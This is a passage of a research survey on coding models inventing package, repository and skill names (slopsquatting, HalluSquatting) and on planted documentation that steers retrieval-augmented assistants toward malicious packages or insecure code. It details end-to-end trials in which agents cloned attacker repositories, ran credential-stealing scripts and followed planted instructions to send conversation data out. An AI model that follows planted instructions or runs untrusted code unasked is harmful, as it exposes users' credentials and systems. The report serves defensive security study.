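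| Model | All mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names by mentions and the lowest by answers, largely because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5 percent of the questions. According to Churilov, invented names averaged 5.2 percent of mentions for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones in the 2024 survey, and the study *Importing Phantoms* found comparable rates on a partly overlapping set of models. The 2026 models are therefore close to the better models of 2024. They may have trained on the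 questions, which have been public since January 2025, so their rates on new questions could be higher.

Hallucination rates are hard to measure because a package and its module can have different names. The package `beautifulsoup4`, for example, is imported as `bs4`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such correct imports as hallucinations. Fixing this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The correction relies on a list of about 1,157 common import names, so the new figures still count some correct imports of less common packages as hallucinations. This makes hallucination look more concentrated on rare libraries than it is.

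### Requests that contain a false name

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) studied induced hallucination using 270 requests that no program can satisfy. Some asked for a package, function or other feature that does not exist, and others for an algorithm that contradicts a known theorem. A good answer would point out the problem. The team also wrote 91 similar requests that could be satisfied, to test whether a model refuses too much.

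The test covered 17 open-weight models with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters. Across all models, 54 percent of the answers to impossible requests were hallucinations and 31 percent were refusals. Most of the remaining answers avoided the problem in an acceptable way, for example by correcting a misspelled name. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 23 percent, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 90 percent. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human labels in 94 percent of a sample of 138. Answers that warned about the problem but supplied the code anyway counted as hallucinations and made up about a fifth of the total.

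The models were far better at noticing misspelled package names than correctly spelled names of packages that don't exist. They hallucinated in 14 percent of answers to requests with a misspelled name, compared with 94 percent for nonexistent npm packages, 87 percent for Rust packages and 63 percent for PyPI packages. The rate also varied with the wording of the request, from 43 percent when the user was learning the language to 64 percent when the user wanted an example for internal documentation.

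Increasing model size helped much less with nonexistent packages than with theory. From the smallest group of models to the largest, the hallucination rate fell from 84 to 32 percent for theoretical impossibilities, but only from 100 to 85 percent for npm and Rust packages. This is understandable because well-known theorems appear in many texts, while many real packages are used so rarely that they are hard for a model to distinguish from nonexistent ones. A model that rejected every unfamiliar name would also reject many real packages.

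Dasu and colleagues found only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 answers to the solvable requests. Those requests named real packages chosen to do the same job as the invented ones, but the team did not vary how obscure the packages were. It remains open whether a model that refuses nonexistent packages would also refuse obscure real ones.

These percentages do not describe everyday use, because every impossible request contains a trap. DeepSeek V3.2, which was tested in both studies, accepted all 12 nonexistent npm packages in the induced test, but only 0.81 percent of its answers to ordinary JavaScript questions contained an invented package. (Churilov notes that the provider may have changed the model behind that name around the time of the test.) If one in 1,000 JavaScript requests named a nonexistent package, 1,000 requests would produce about eight natural hallucinations and one induced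 one. Nobody knows the real share of such requests, and Dasu and colleagues warn that the absolute rates apply only to their benchmark, partly because the wording affects them so strongly.

Induced hallucination still matters because models can encounter false names that the user didn't make up. A coding agent that reads an instruction file mentioning `react-codeshift`, a name an earlier model invented, is in much the same position as a model in the induced test. If the agent accepts the name, it passes the mistake on.

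### Whether rare and recent topics are worse

Jain and colleagues could sort functions by frequency because the functions exist. An invented package has no frequency of its own, so researchers would have to measure how much code covers the topic of each question. Churilov did not do this, but other breakdowns give some indirect evidence.

Models invented packages more often when answering questions about recent topics. The questions in the 2024 survey apparently came either from any period or from the year before they were collected. On Stack Overflow questions, 2.28 percent of packages were invented for the first group and 3.10 percent for the more recent one. On questions written by a model, the shares were 4.79 and 5.44 percent. All five models did worse on the more recent group in both cases. Those topics were no longer new when the models were tested, and the models had probably trained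 on code that dealt with them. There may still have been less of that code, but the two groups could also differ in subject or difficulty.

Every model also invented names at a higher rate on questions written by a language model than on questions from Stack Overflow. Churilov suggests this may be because the generated questions are less like the models' training data. This fits the idea that models invent more when requests are unfamiliar, but nobody measured how unfamiliar the questions were.

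Models may avoid inventing some names by recommending familiar libraries. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) found that the libraries models recommended had a median age of more than seven years. A user who leaves the choice open will therefore usually get an established library. Invented names are probably more common when a request rules out the familiar options, for example by asking for something new or highly specialised. Dasu and colleagues cite earlier work in which requests for libraries from a future date led to invented imports, but such requests also imply that a suitable library exists, which partly induces the error.

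Comparisons between programming languages are also inconsistent. In Churilov's test, all five models invented more Python packages than JavaScript packages, although npm has about five times as many entries as PyPI. The 2024 survey found the opposite. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's conventions better, while Python's package names follow several patterns and often differ from the module names. In the induced test, invented packages were much more common for npm than for PyPI.

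*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that the first studies concentrated on mainstream languages and left the question open for others. Some of those other languages have much higher rates. In the 2026 study of eight models, 63.1 percent of the Rust packages named by one model were invented, as were 53.9 percent of the Ruby packages named by another. Both models were very small, with around one billion parameters, so these figures can't show how much of the problem is due to the language. There is good evidence that errors in functions increase as examples become scarcer, and the same is likely true of packages, though this is largely untested.

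### Thin evidence without an attacker

The counting formula used earlier for poisoning also applies to invented names. When the model has seen no examples of a context, its prediction depends only on the completion's prior. A name like `react-codeshift` has a fairly high prior because it follows familiar patterns, and there are few or no clean examples to correct it. More clean examples would make poisoning harder and invented names less likely.

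But no attacker influenced the model in this case, so there may be no bad files to remove from the training data. Developers have to intervene in the model or its output instead. Liu and colleagues adjust a small set of added parameters to make invented names less likely, and *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model generates them.

An attacker who relies on invented packages also has less control than one who poisons a model, who can choose the library, the insecure option and the code in which it should appear. The attacker has to prompt models to find out which package names they invent, and can only hope that other users will get the same ones.

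## How often invented package names recur, and what happens when they are registered

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if models give it to other people after the attacker has registered it. A rough estimate of what a name is worth multiplies three quantities:

installations = questions × P(name) × P(install)

Here *questions* is the number of relevant questions people ask, P(name) is the probability that an answer contains the name, and P(install) is the share of those answers that lead a person or agent to install the package. If people ask 100,000 questions about a topic, one answer in 1,000 contains the name, and one in ten of those answers leads to an installation, the attacker gets ten installations. An outsider can directly estimate only P(name), by asking a model many questions.

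Package registries have better evidence, because their servers log requests for packages that don't exist. *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (2025) traces the word "slopsquatting" to an April 2025 conversation about these logs, which could reveal which missing packages people try to install most often. But a failed request does not show whether the name came from a model, a typing error or an old tutorial.

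### The same question asked ten times

The standard baseline is the survey that Spracklen and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They tested 16 models available in early 2024 and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Only about 7 percent of the output contained an installation command, so they also asked each model which packages were needed, once for the code it had written and once for the original question. They then compared the package names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

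The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7 percent) were of packages that did not exist. This is a share of mentions, not of code samples. There were 205,474 distinct invented names, so each appeared about twice on average across all the tests. If the names were random, most of them would be useless to an attacker.

To test whether invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. This test covered only Python and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B). The original name came back in all ten answers in 43 percent of cases and never came back in 39 percent, with the other 18 percent in between. If every name had the same chance of recurring, large groups at both extremes would be unlikely, so the models evidently produce two sorts of invented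 names, stable ones and one-off ones.

Choosing questions that had already produced an invented name favours stable names, because a name that appears in one answer out of a hundred will rarely get into such a sample. But an attacker who asks a question once and notes the invented name has made the same selection, so 43 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the name is stable for that exact question. Other users will phrase the question differently, and the test did not vary the wording.

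The names that recur are probably the model's top predictions rather than products of random sampling. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared ordinary sampling with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable token. Greedy decoding reduced the average share of invented Python packages across eight models only from 24.7 to 19.3 percent. Spracklen and colleagues likewise found that discarding improbable tokens did not reduce the number of invented names. Very high temperatures increased it, and at the highest settings the open models invented more packages than they named correctly.

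A name that one model repeats may never appear in any other model's output. In the 2024 data, 81 percent of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, even though several models were versions from the same families. An attacker also could not find many of the names by misspelling real ones. Only 13.4 percent of the invented Python names were within two characters of an existing package, and 48.6 percent differed from the nearest one by six characters or more. Another 8.7 percent were real npm packages that the models had assigned to the wrong language.

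### Names that five models share

In Churilov's 2026 replication, each of the five models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages it named. The 199,840 answers contained 2,282 distinct invented names, 104 of which appeared in the answers of all five models. The following table combines his counts.

| Invented by | Distinct names | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
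| One to four models | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |

The shared names make up less than 5 percent of the list but 42 percent of all mentions. An attacker would therefore gain far more by registering a shared name than a typical one, and a single registration could reach users of four AI companies. Finding such names is also cheap, as Churilov estimates that all the answers cost about $1,160 in fees to the model providers.

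Even a shared name appeared only about once in 7,700 answers, because the questions cover all kinds of Python and JavaScript programming. The rate must be much higher for questions on the relevant topic, but each model answered each question only once, so the data do not show how often a model repeats a name when asked the same question again.

Many of the shared names also can't be registered. Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a software security company. PyPI replied that its rules allowed 41 of the more than one hundred Python names to be registered. Socket considered 12 of the 18 npm names open. Four of the others were `@ember/` names, which outsiders can't register.

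More than half of the 104 names are one character away from a registered package. This suggests that the names models agree on are closer to real ones than invented names in general, but it is only limited evidence, because PyPI alone has about 857,000 names and many short strings are close to one of them by chance. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 names are within two characters of a registered package.

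### Correct imports counted as inventions

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names. Most of the difference comes from correct imports, such as `bs4`, that those versions mistook for invented packages. A name that appears only in `import` statements no longer counts as invented if Churilov's list of module names links it to an existing package. If the name appears even once in an installation command, this exemption doesn't apply, because `pip install` fetches whatever is registered under that exact name. The rule removed 26 names from the shared list. Claude Haiku 4.5's total fell by 296 mentions, 189 of them because of this rule.

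Churilov also replaced old lists of packages with checks of the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two different methods failed to find it in two rounds of checks at least 12 hours apart. He then compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so that a name registered after the answer would still count as invented.

The correction makes the rates a more accurate measure of what models write, but it leaves out one mistake users can make. Someone who runs correct code and sees that a module is missing may try to install a package with the module's name, which may be unregistered or registered by an attacker. Spracklen and colleagues' method came closer to capturing this, because they asked the model which packages to install. The two studies used the same questions but extracted the names differently, so the match between the 2026 rates and those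 of the best 2024 models is only approximate.

It also applies only to the strongest models. The eight models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, some of them very small, still invented an average of 24.7 percent of the Python packages they named. That average would have been 32.3 percent if the study had not corrected for modules that come with Python and need no installation.

### Registrations after an accidental leak

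On April 30, 2026, a day after sending the shared names to PyPI and Socket, Churilov put the full list in a public repository by mistake. It stayed there until November 7, and an open archive also held a copy. Some of the names had also appeared in his paper. The other invented names had never been public, so he could test whether publishing a name makes people register it. He chose the groups and the main test before checking any registrations.

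The main comparison group for the shared names was 128 names that exactly four models had invented, rather than all the other names, because names that five models invent may be more attractive to begin with. Churilov compared the two groups only within bands of similar frequency and length, which left 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones.

| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered |
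|---|---|---|
| Main test, similar names only | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 |
| All invented names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

In the main test, the difference was −2.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5). Publication had no visible effect, but the test could not have detected a small one. If 1 percent of names are normally registered, a test of this size would reliably detect a rise only if the rate among published names reached about 10.5 percent. A rise from 1 to 3 percent would also fit the data.

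The leak also gave the names little exposure. The archived copy had only 20 downloads, and Churilov found one public copy of the repository. PyPI had judged many of the Python names unavailable, so the published group also contained names that nobody could have registered. The experiment shows that about six months on an obscure public page did not lead to a surge in registrations. A widely circulated list could have a different effect.

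The overall rate of about 1 percent does not measure how many registrations were due to hallucination. People constantly register new packages with plausible names, and some would have chosen these names without a model. The study had no comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had invented, so it could not estimate how many.

A registration also does not show the registrant's motive. Of the 24 previously unpublished names, 22 now belong to packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect. One is an empty package whose publisher calls it a reservation. The last had contained malware, which npm had already replaced with a placeholder. The one published name that someone registered is also an empty package. So one of the 25 registrations is known to have involved malware, though the 22 uninspected packages may include more.

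The models also suggested at least 23 names that malware had used before the test, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries had removed those packages. Churilov considers such names natural targets for slopsquatting. The immediate danger is smaller for the npm names, because npm's placeholder normally prevents anyone else from taking them.

It is unclear why models suggest these names. The models could have learned them from code that mentioned the packages while they existed, or the attackers may have chosen plausible names that models also tend to generate. The 2024 survey offers a little evidence against the first explanation. It found 12,871 packages that existed between 2020 and 2022 and had since disappeared from PyPI, but the models produced only 133 of those names.

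Churilov identified the malware through OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software. A package listed there was not necessarily part of a criminal attack. According to OpenSourceMalware, between 25 and 41 percent of the malicious packages added to OSV between October 2024 and January 2025 came from researchers seeking bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws.

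### Four cases from the registries

Reports on slopsquatting often cite the same few cases, some of which prove more than others. The table below shows what happened to each package and, separately, the evidence that a model invented its name.

| Case | What it was | Did the name come from a model? | Reported downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | Demonstration | Models suggested it repeatedly, but people could also guess it | 15,000 or 30,000 in about three months |
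| `react-codeshift` | Defensive registration | Very probably | About 74 on the first day, then 1 to 4 a day |
| `unused-imports` | Real malicious package | Unproven | 233 a week |
| PhantomRaven | Real malicious campaign | Unproven for the campaign as a whole | More than 86,000 in total |

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, put 2,500 programming questions to several models and looked for invented package names that recurred, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a summary of his work. One was `huggingface-cli`, and he uploaded a harmless package under that name to PyPI. A real command called `huggingface-cli` came with a package called `huggingface_hub`, so a person who knew the command could get the package name wrong without consulting a model.

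Accounts differ on the number of downloads. The summary gives 30,000 in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024 and notes that their cause is unclear. Some of the demand came from written instructions. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the installation guide for GraphTranslator, a project of the Chinese company Alibaba, told users to install the invented package. Anyone who followed the guide would have downloaded Lanyado's package, even if they had never used an AI model. The case shows that an attacker could have reached many machines under this name, but not how many of the installations a model directly caused.

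The origin of `react-codeshift`, the name from the model-written instruction files, is much clearer. Eriksen registered the empty package defensively, and no attack took place. The files tell agents to run the package with `npx`, a tool that downloads an npm package and immediately runs it. If the package is not yet on the machine, `npx` normally asks for confirmation, but Eriksen thinks both people and agents tend to confirm without checking.

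Total download counts can mislead because a new npm package typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day from services that copy the registry and programs that scan it for malware. The daily count then drops to zero if nobody wants the package. In Eriksen's figures, `react-codeshift` had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these 12 later downloads to agents following the instruction files. That is plausible, but download counts can't distinguish agents from people who copied the command or from other researchers.

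An unregistered package name in someone's instructions may not have come from a model. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a project's official documentation and finding that the package he was supposed to run had never existed. A search for unregistered names finds both model and human mistakes, so each name needs its own investigation.

The package `unused-imports` contained real malware. Its name resembles that of a genuine tool, `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, which finds unneeded imports in JavaScript programs. A model or a person could easily drop the prefix. Durnas writes in *What is Slopsquatting?* that the name fits the pattern of slopsquatting but that she cannot prove what the attacker intended. The package still had 233 downloads a week in early February. She mentions several possible reasons besides AI suggestions, including old documentation and other packages that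 depend on it. Mirrors and scanners may also account for some of the downloads.

The same package also appears in the PhantomRaven campaign, so the two cases are not independent. The security company Koi reported the campaign in October 2025 and counted 126 malicious npm packages. The packages listed a dependency at an outside web address, so the harmful code arrived only during installation and simple scans missed it. Koi interpreted some of the names as slopsquatting because they resembled names that models tend to invent. That resemblance is weak evidence that the attacker chose the names by questioning models, and the total number of downloads is a poor measure of how many people a model sent to the packages.

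None of the four cases documents the whole chain, in which a model invents a name, an attacker registers it because of that, and a later user of the model installs the malware. The malware that Churilov found under an invented name is closer, since the model's answer demonstrably came first, but nobody has shown that the attacker knew of the answer or that a model's answer led anyone to the package.

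### Invented addresses for real projects

Models may have to guess account names as well as package names. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks a coding agent to fetch a project from GitHub. The project's address includes the name of the account that owns it, but users usually remember only the project's name. They ask the agent to "clone" (copy) the project by that name, and the agent has to supply the owner. If it invents an account that doesn't exist, an attacker can open that account and put a project of the same name there. The researchers call this HalluSquatting.

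They first tested six models from 2025 without tools, asking each model 100 times to write a command for cloning each of 15 projects. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and were popular at the time of the test. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018. The models gave a wrong address in 92.4 percent of the answers about recent projects and 0.9 percent of those about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a recent project and a model, none of the 100 answers was right.

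Spira and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data. Every recent project that a model located correctly was older than that model's official training cutoff. The old projects were also among the most popular on GitHub, with more than 180,000 stars each, while the recent ones had at most about 51,000. But popularity at the time of the request could not help a model that had never seen the project.

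A poisoner who targets an obscure library faces few clean examples but also reaches few programmers. A new project can interest many programmers while it is still missing from a model's training data, so for a while an attacker can face few clean examples and still reach many people. A later model's training data may include the project, but by then there will be other new projects that it lacks.

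In 27 percent of the answers about recent projects, the owner was an account that did not exist and that anyone, including an attacker, could have opened. Many of the other answers named an existing account unrelated to the project, which an attacker could not open. The invented owners were fairly predictable. All six models sometimes used the project's name as the account name, and in 26 of the 60 combinations a single address made up more than half of the answers.

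### When an agent looks the address up

An agent can search the web before fetching anything instead of relying on the model's memory. In one set of tests with Cursor CLI, a command-line coding agent, 93.4 percent of the addresses were correct when the agent searched first, while 99.1 percent were wrong when it did not. The agent decided when to search, so the groups were not randomly assigned, but the models did so badly without a search that searching almost certainly caused the difference.

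Whether an agent searched depended on the model and on small changes in wording. The next table shows results for five recent projects in Cursor CLI, with 100 runs for each combination. The first figure is the share of runs with a search, and the second is the share of wrong addresses.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Clone X" | 99% / 12% | 21% / 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | 95% / 13% | 53% / 49% |
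| "Print a shell command to clone X" | 2% / 98% | 49% / 50% |

Gemini apparently searched when it was about to fetch the project itself, but not when it only had to write the command. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched more often when it only had to write the command. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in the team's broader test with the same agent. Gemini CLI, Google's own coding agent, searched in only about 15 percent of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 82 percent of the addresses it produced were wrong. The rate of invented names therefore depends on the whole tool, not just the model inside it.

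A search can also find the wrong project. One project shared its name with others, and Gemini chose a wrong address in 55 percent of its "clone" runs, even though it searched every time.

### From a wrong address to running code

To test the complete attack, Spira and colleagues chose a popular project that lets people use AirPods with non-Apple devices. They registered the account name that models most often invented for the project's owner and briefly placed their own files there, including a script disguised as an installation check. The script collected login credentials and sent them to the team's server. The credentials on the test machines were fake.

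The following table shows how many of 20 trials reached each stage in six coding assistants.

| Assistant | Model | Fetched the false project | Ran the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 | 9 |

The assistants fetched the false project in 72 of 120 trials and ran the script in 44. The attack can succeed from start to finish in all six tools, but the table is a poor ranking of them because each had only 20 trials and nearly every one used a different model. The researchers chose a project whose owner the models often got wrong, so the rates don't apply to GitHub projects in general.

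A malicious package typically runs the attacker's code when it is installed or imported. Cloning a project only copies files, so the attack also depends on the agent reading the project's instructions and following them. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes did so right after the download, without another request from the user. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat did so only after a harmless follow-up such as "how to run it". In a separate test, the instructions told some of the agents to send a summary of the conversation to the team's server, which they could do without running any script from the project.

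The user has less chance to notice the mistake than in the older form of slopsquatting, where they could read the suggested installation command and look up the package. Here the user asked for a real project by its correct name, and the invented part appears only in a command that the agent writes and may run without asking.

### Skills with the wrong name

Spira and colleagues found a similar problem with skills, which are sets of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an AI assistant a new task. They studied ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, which held more than 56,000 skills. Each skill has a title for people to read and a separate registered name, and the two can differ as much as the names of a Python module and its package.

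OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was asked to install each of 14 skills ten times. In 127 of the 140 trials, it chose a name that nobody had registered. The skills were picked because their names seemed likely to cause trouble, so this is not the failure rate for an average skill. Still, one of them was the second most downloaded on the marketplace, with 212,000 installations. Four models tried to install that skill ten times each. All 40 attempts failed, and 38 of them ended at the same unregistered name.

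The assistants made that mistake by dropping one of the correct words in the user's request, so missing training data does not explain it well. Spira and colleagues trace the omission to the marketplace's installation guide, which the assistant reads before every installation and which repeats the dropped word so often that the model seems to treat it as filler. Every assistant that loads the guide can make the same error, however well known the skill is.

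To test the complete attack, the team registered such a name and tried it on three assistants, with ten trials for each combination of assistant, model and type of attack. The planted instructions worked in 40 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the combination. The rate was lowest for running code with a GPT-5.4 model in OpenClaw, which installed the false skill in all ten trials but ran the code in only four. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three assistants installed the skill and ran the code in every trial.

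## Planted advice in documentation that coding assistants retrieve

The assistants that installed the wrong skill had first read the marketplace's installation guide. Coding assistants also read other text while they work, such as manuals, forum posts and other people's code, and an attacker can write some of it. An attacker who does so doesn't have to influence the training data or wait for a model to invent a name.

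### How retrieval works

In retrieval, an assistant searches for relevant text before it answers and adds what it finds to its prompt. In a common design, the developer splits manuals and code into short documents, and an embedding model converts each one into a list of numbers, so that documents about similar things get similar lists. When a programmer asks a question, the search tool converts it in the same way and picks the few documents whose lists are closest to the question's. Coding agents can also search the web, open pages and follow links.

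Jain and colleagues' tests of cloud functions showed that retrieval is most useful for libraries that rarely appear in the training data. Package maintainers also have an interest in retrieval. In the forum post *Improving the experience of working with Julia packages with llms.txt*, a maintainer describes publishing a summary for AI tools alongside the ordinary manual, so that the tools write better code in Julia, a less common programming language.

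An attacker can publish a page just as easily. The next table compares this route with data poisoning.

| | Poisoned training data | Planted page |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has to overcome | Training filters and clean examples | Competing search results and what the model has already learned |
| When the attack starts to work | After a developer trains a model on the data | As soon as the search tool can find the page |
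| When it stops | When users move to a model without the poison | When the page disappears from the sources the tool searches |
| Who is exposed | Users of that model who write code in the trigger context | Users of any model whose tool retrieves the page |

The difference in duration matters because developers can't easily remove what a model has learned. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a case without an attacker. MCP servers are programs that connect AI agents to outside services, and the maintainers of several early ones stopped patching them by May 2025. The security company Glow reviewed sessions in which agents had installed or suggested such outdated servers. In 98 percent of those sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the name from the model's training data. (The sample contained only sessions with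 an outdated server, so it doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.)

Retrieved text does not always override what a model learned in training. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway. An attacker's planted page may also be ignored if the model already has a strong habit that conflicts with it.

### Replacing a well-known library

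In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tested whether planted documents could make a model import a malicious package in place of a popular library. Their attacker can add documents to the collection that an assistant searches, but cannot change or delete existing ones. The attacker has no access to the inner workings of the search tool or the language model and doesn't know what users will ask, but can collect many similar questions. The last step depends on a programmer running the suggested code and installing whatever package is missing.

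The team built collections of Python, Rust and JavaScript code and used 80 percent of a set of real programming questions to prepare the planted documents. These contained comments that recommended the malicious package and text that raised the documents' rank in the search results. For each of the remaining questions, the search tool added the ten best matches to the prompt. An attack succeeded if the model's code imported the malicious package.

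The following table shows the results for eight of the libraries. The third column is the average number of planted documents among the ten that the tool retrieved.

| Library | Planted share of the collection | Planted among ten | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | 0.15% | 7.4 | 67.7% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| numpy (Python) | 0.17% | 4.8 | 19.4% | 20.9% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
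| pandas (Python) | 0.21% | 6.9 | 36.0% | 38.4% | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| requests (Python) | 0.02% | 5.3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| scraper (Rust) | 0.27% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 95.9% |
| ndarray (Rust) | 0.17% | 6.6 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| moment (JavaScript) | 1.56% | 2.3 | 9.3% | 11.6% | 4.7% | 14.0% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | 2.81% | 1.7 | 10.3% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 5.1% |

An attacker therefore doesn't need a rare library. Programmers use matplotlib and pandas constantly, and the models had surely seen them in a great many files, yet every model in the table sometimes imported the malicious substitute. The measure doesn't exclude answers that also imported the genuine library, but the attacker only needs the malicious package to be installed.

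But the results vary widely. The paper's abstract gives success rates above 50 percent for matplotlib, but only one of the six target models, GPT-4o-mini, reached that level. GPT-4 Turbo, which is not in the table, imported the malicious package in only 3.2 percent of its answers about matplotlib. Some rates also rest on few questions. The rates for the requests library are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that it had only eight questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

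The planted documents' share of the whole collection is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because they compete for places in the results mainly with documents that mention the same library. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3, the attack on matplotlib began to work better once planted documents exceeded 0.01 percent of the collection, which was 3 percent of the documents that mention matplotlib. At that ratio, the 0.15 percent in the table is about 45 percent of the matplotlib documents, though rounding makes this figure rough. In the JavaScript attacks, planted documents made up a much larger share of the collection but filled only about two of the ten places.

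Success also depended on which embedding model the search tool used. The team prepared its documents with one embedding model and then tested three others. For pandas, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 36.0 percent with the original embedding model and 30.2, 15.1 and 1.2 percent with the others. For the machine learning library scikit-learn, it fell from 45.2 percent to 12.9 percent with one alternative and to zero with the other two. An attacker who doesn't know which embedding model a company uses may therefore do far worse than the table suggests. But a simple recommendation, with no text added to improve its ranking, still succeeded in 19.4 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers about matplotlib.

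Ye and colleagues also report that the attack worked on the coding tools Cursor and Copilot, but they give no success rates for them.

### Copying insecure code from a single example

A planted document can also lead a model to write insecure code that uses only genuine libraries, the same harm as in the poisoning experiments. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) planted one example for each programming task. They took ordinary functions in Java and C, introduced a security flaw into each and added comments that falsely described the code as safe. They mixed the 85 planted functions with 12,053 unaltered ones, so each task's example made up about 0.008 percent of the collection.

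All 85 planted functions appeared among the top three results for the matching request. The next table shows how often three open-weight models then wrote code with the intended flaw, for seven of the ten weaknesses and overall. The last row gives the results with CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt.

| Weakness | Qwen 3.5 9B | Code Llama 13B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B |
|---|---|---|---|
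| Code injection | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Server-side request forgery | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Input validation | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Path traversal | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cross-site scripting | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| SQL injection | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All ten weaknesses | 68 of 85 | 79 of 85 | 68 of 85 |
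| All ten, with the defence | 34 of 85 | 60 of 85 | 51 of 85 |

(Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses of the attacker's choice. Deserialization rebuilds a program's objects from stored data, and with data from an attacker it can run the attacker's code.)

Without the defence, the models reproduced the flaw in 80 to 93 percent of cases. The attack used only one example per task, compared with 140 insecure files in the CodeGen trials. The difference makes sense because the example is in the model's context when it writes the code, whereas a poisoned training file is one of a great many that shaped its parameters.

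These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve in practice. Each request described what a planted function was meant to do, so the request matched the function unusually closely. The rates also include flaws that the models would have written without the planted example. The models are small by current standards, with 9 to 16 billion parameters. Another language model judged whether each answer was vulnerable.

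Gadey and colleagues suggest that attackers found it somewhat harder to induce SQL injection flaws because models have strongly learned the safe way to write a database query. They also suggest that models tend to replace unsafe deserialization with safer alternatives. If so, what a model learned in training can protect it from bad advice in its prompt. The team didn't measure how often the safe patterns occur in the training data, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

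### Packages that advertise to agents

Attackers may already be writing documentation aimed at coding agents. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink. Over seven months, the company found more than 300 versions of 60 packages, most of which target cryptocurrency developers. ReversingLabs attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

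The campaign used two layers of packages. Those in the first layer served as bait. They offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code, but they depended on packages in the second layer, which npm installed along with them. The second-layer packages stole passwords and other secrets. When npm removed one of these, the attackers replaced it and kept the first-layer packages, along with any reputation they had gained.

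Each package came with a README, an introductory file, full of praise for how well the package did its job. Pezo infers from these files and the large number of packages that the real targets may have been coding agents looking for a package to fit a particular need. Attackers can also test such text on the same models their targets use, which is harder to do with human victims.

Two cases support this reading. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, wrote that one of the bait packages had a function it needed to create a cryptocurrency token. On February 28, a change to an automated trading program added the same package, and the project's history lists Claude Opus as a co-author. The history doesn't show whether Claude chose the package because of its README or whether a person had asked for it. Two cases are too few to support the article's claim that the campaign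 deceived agents more successfully than people.

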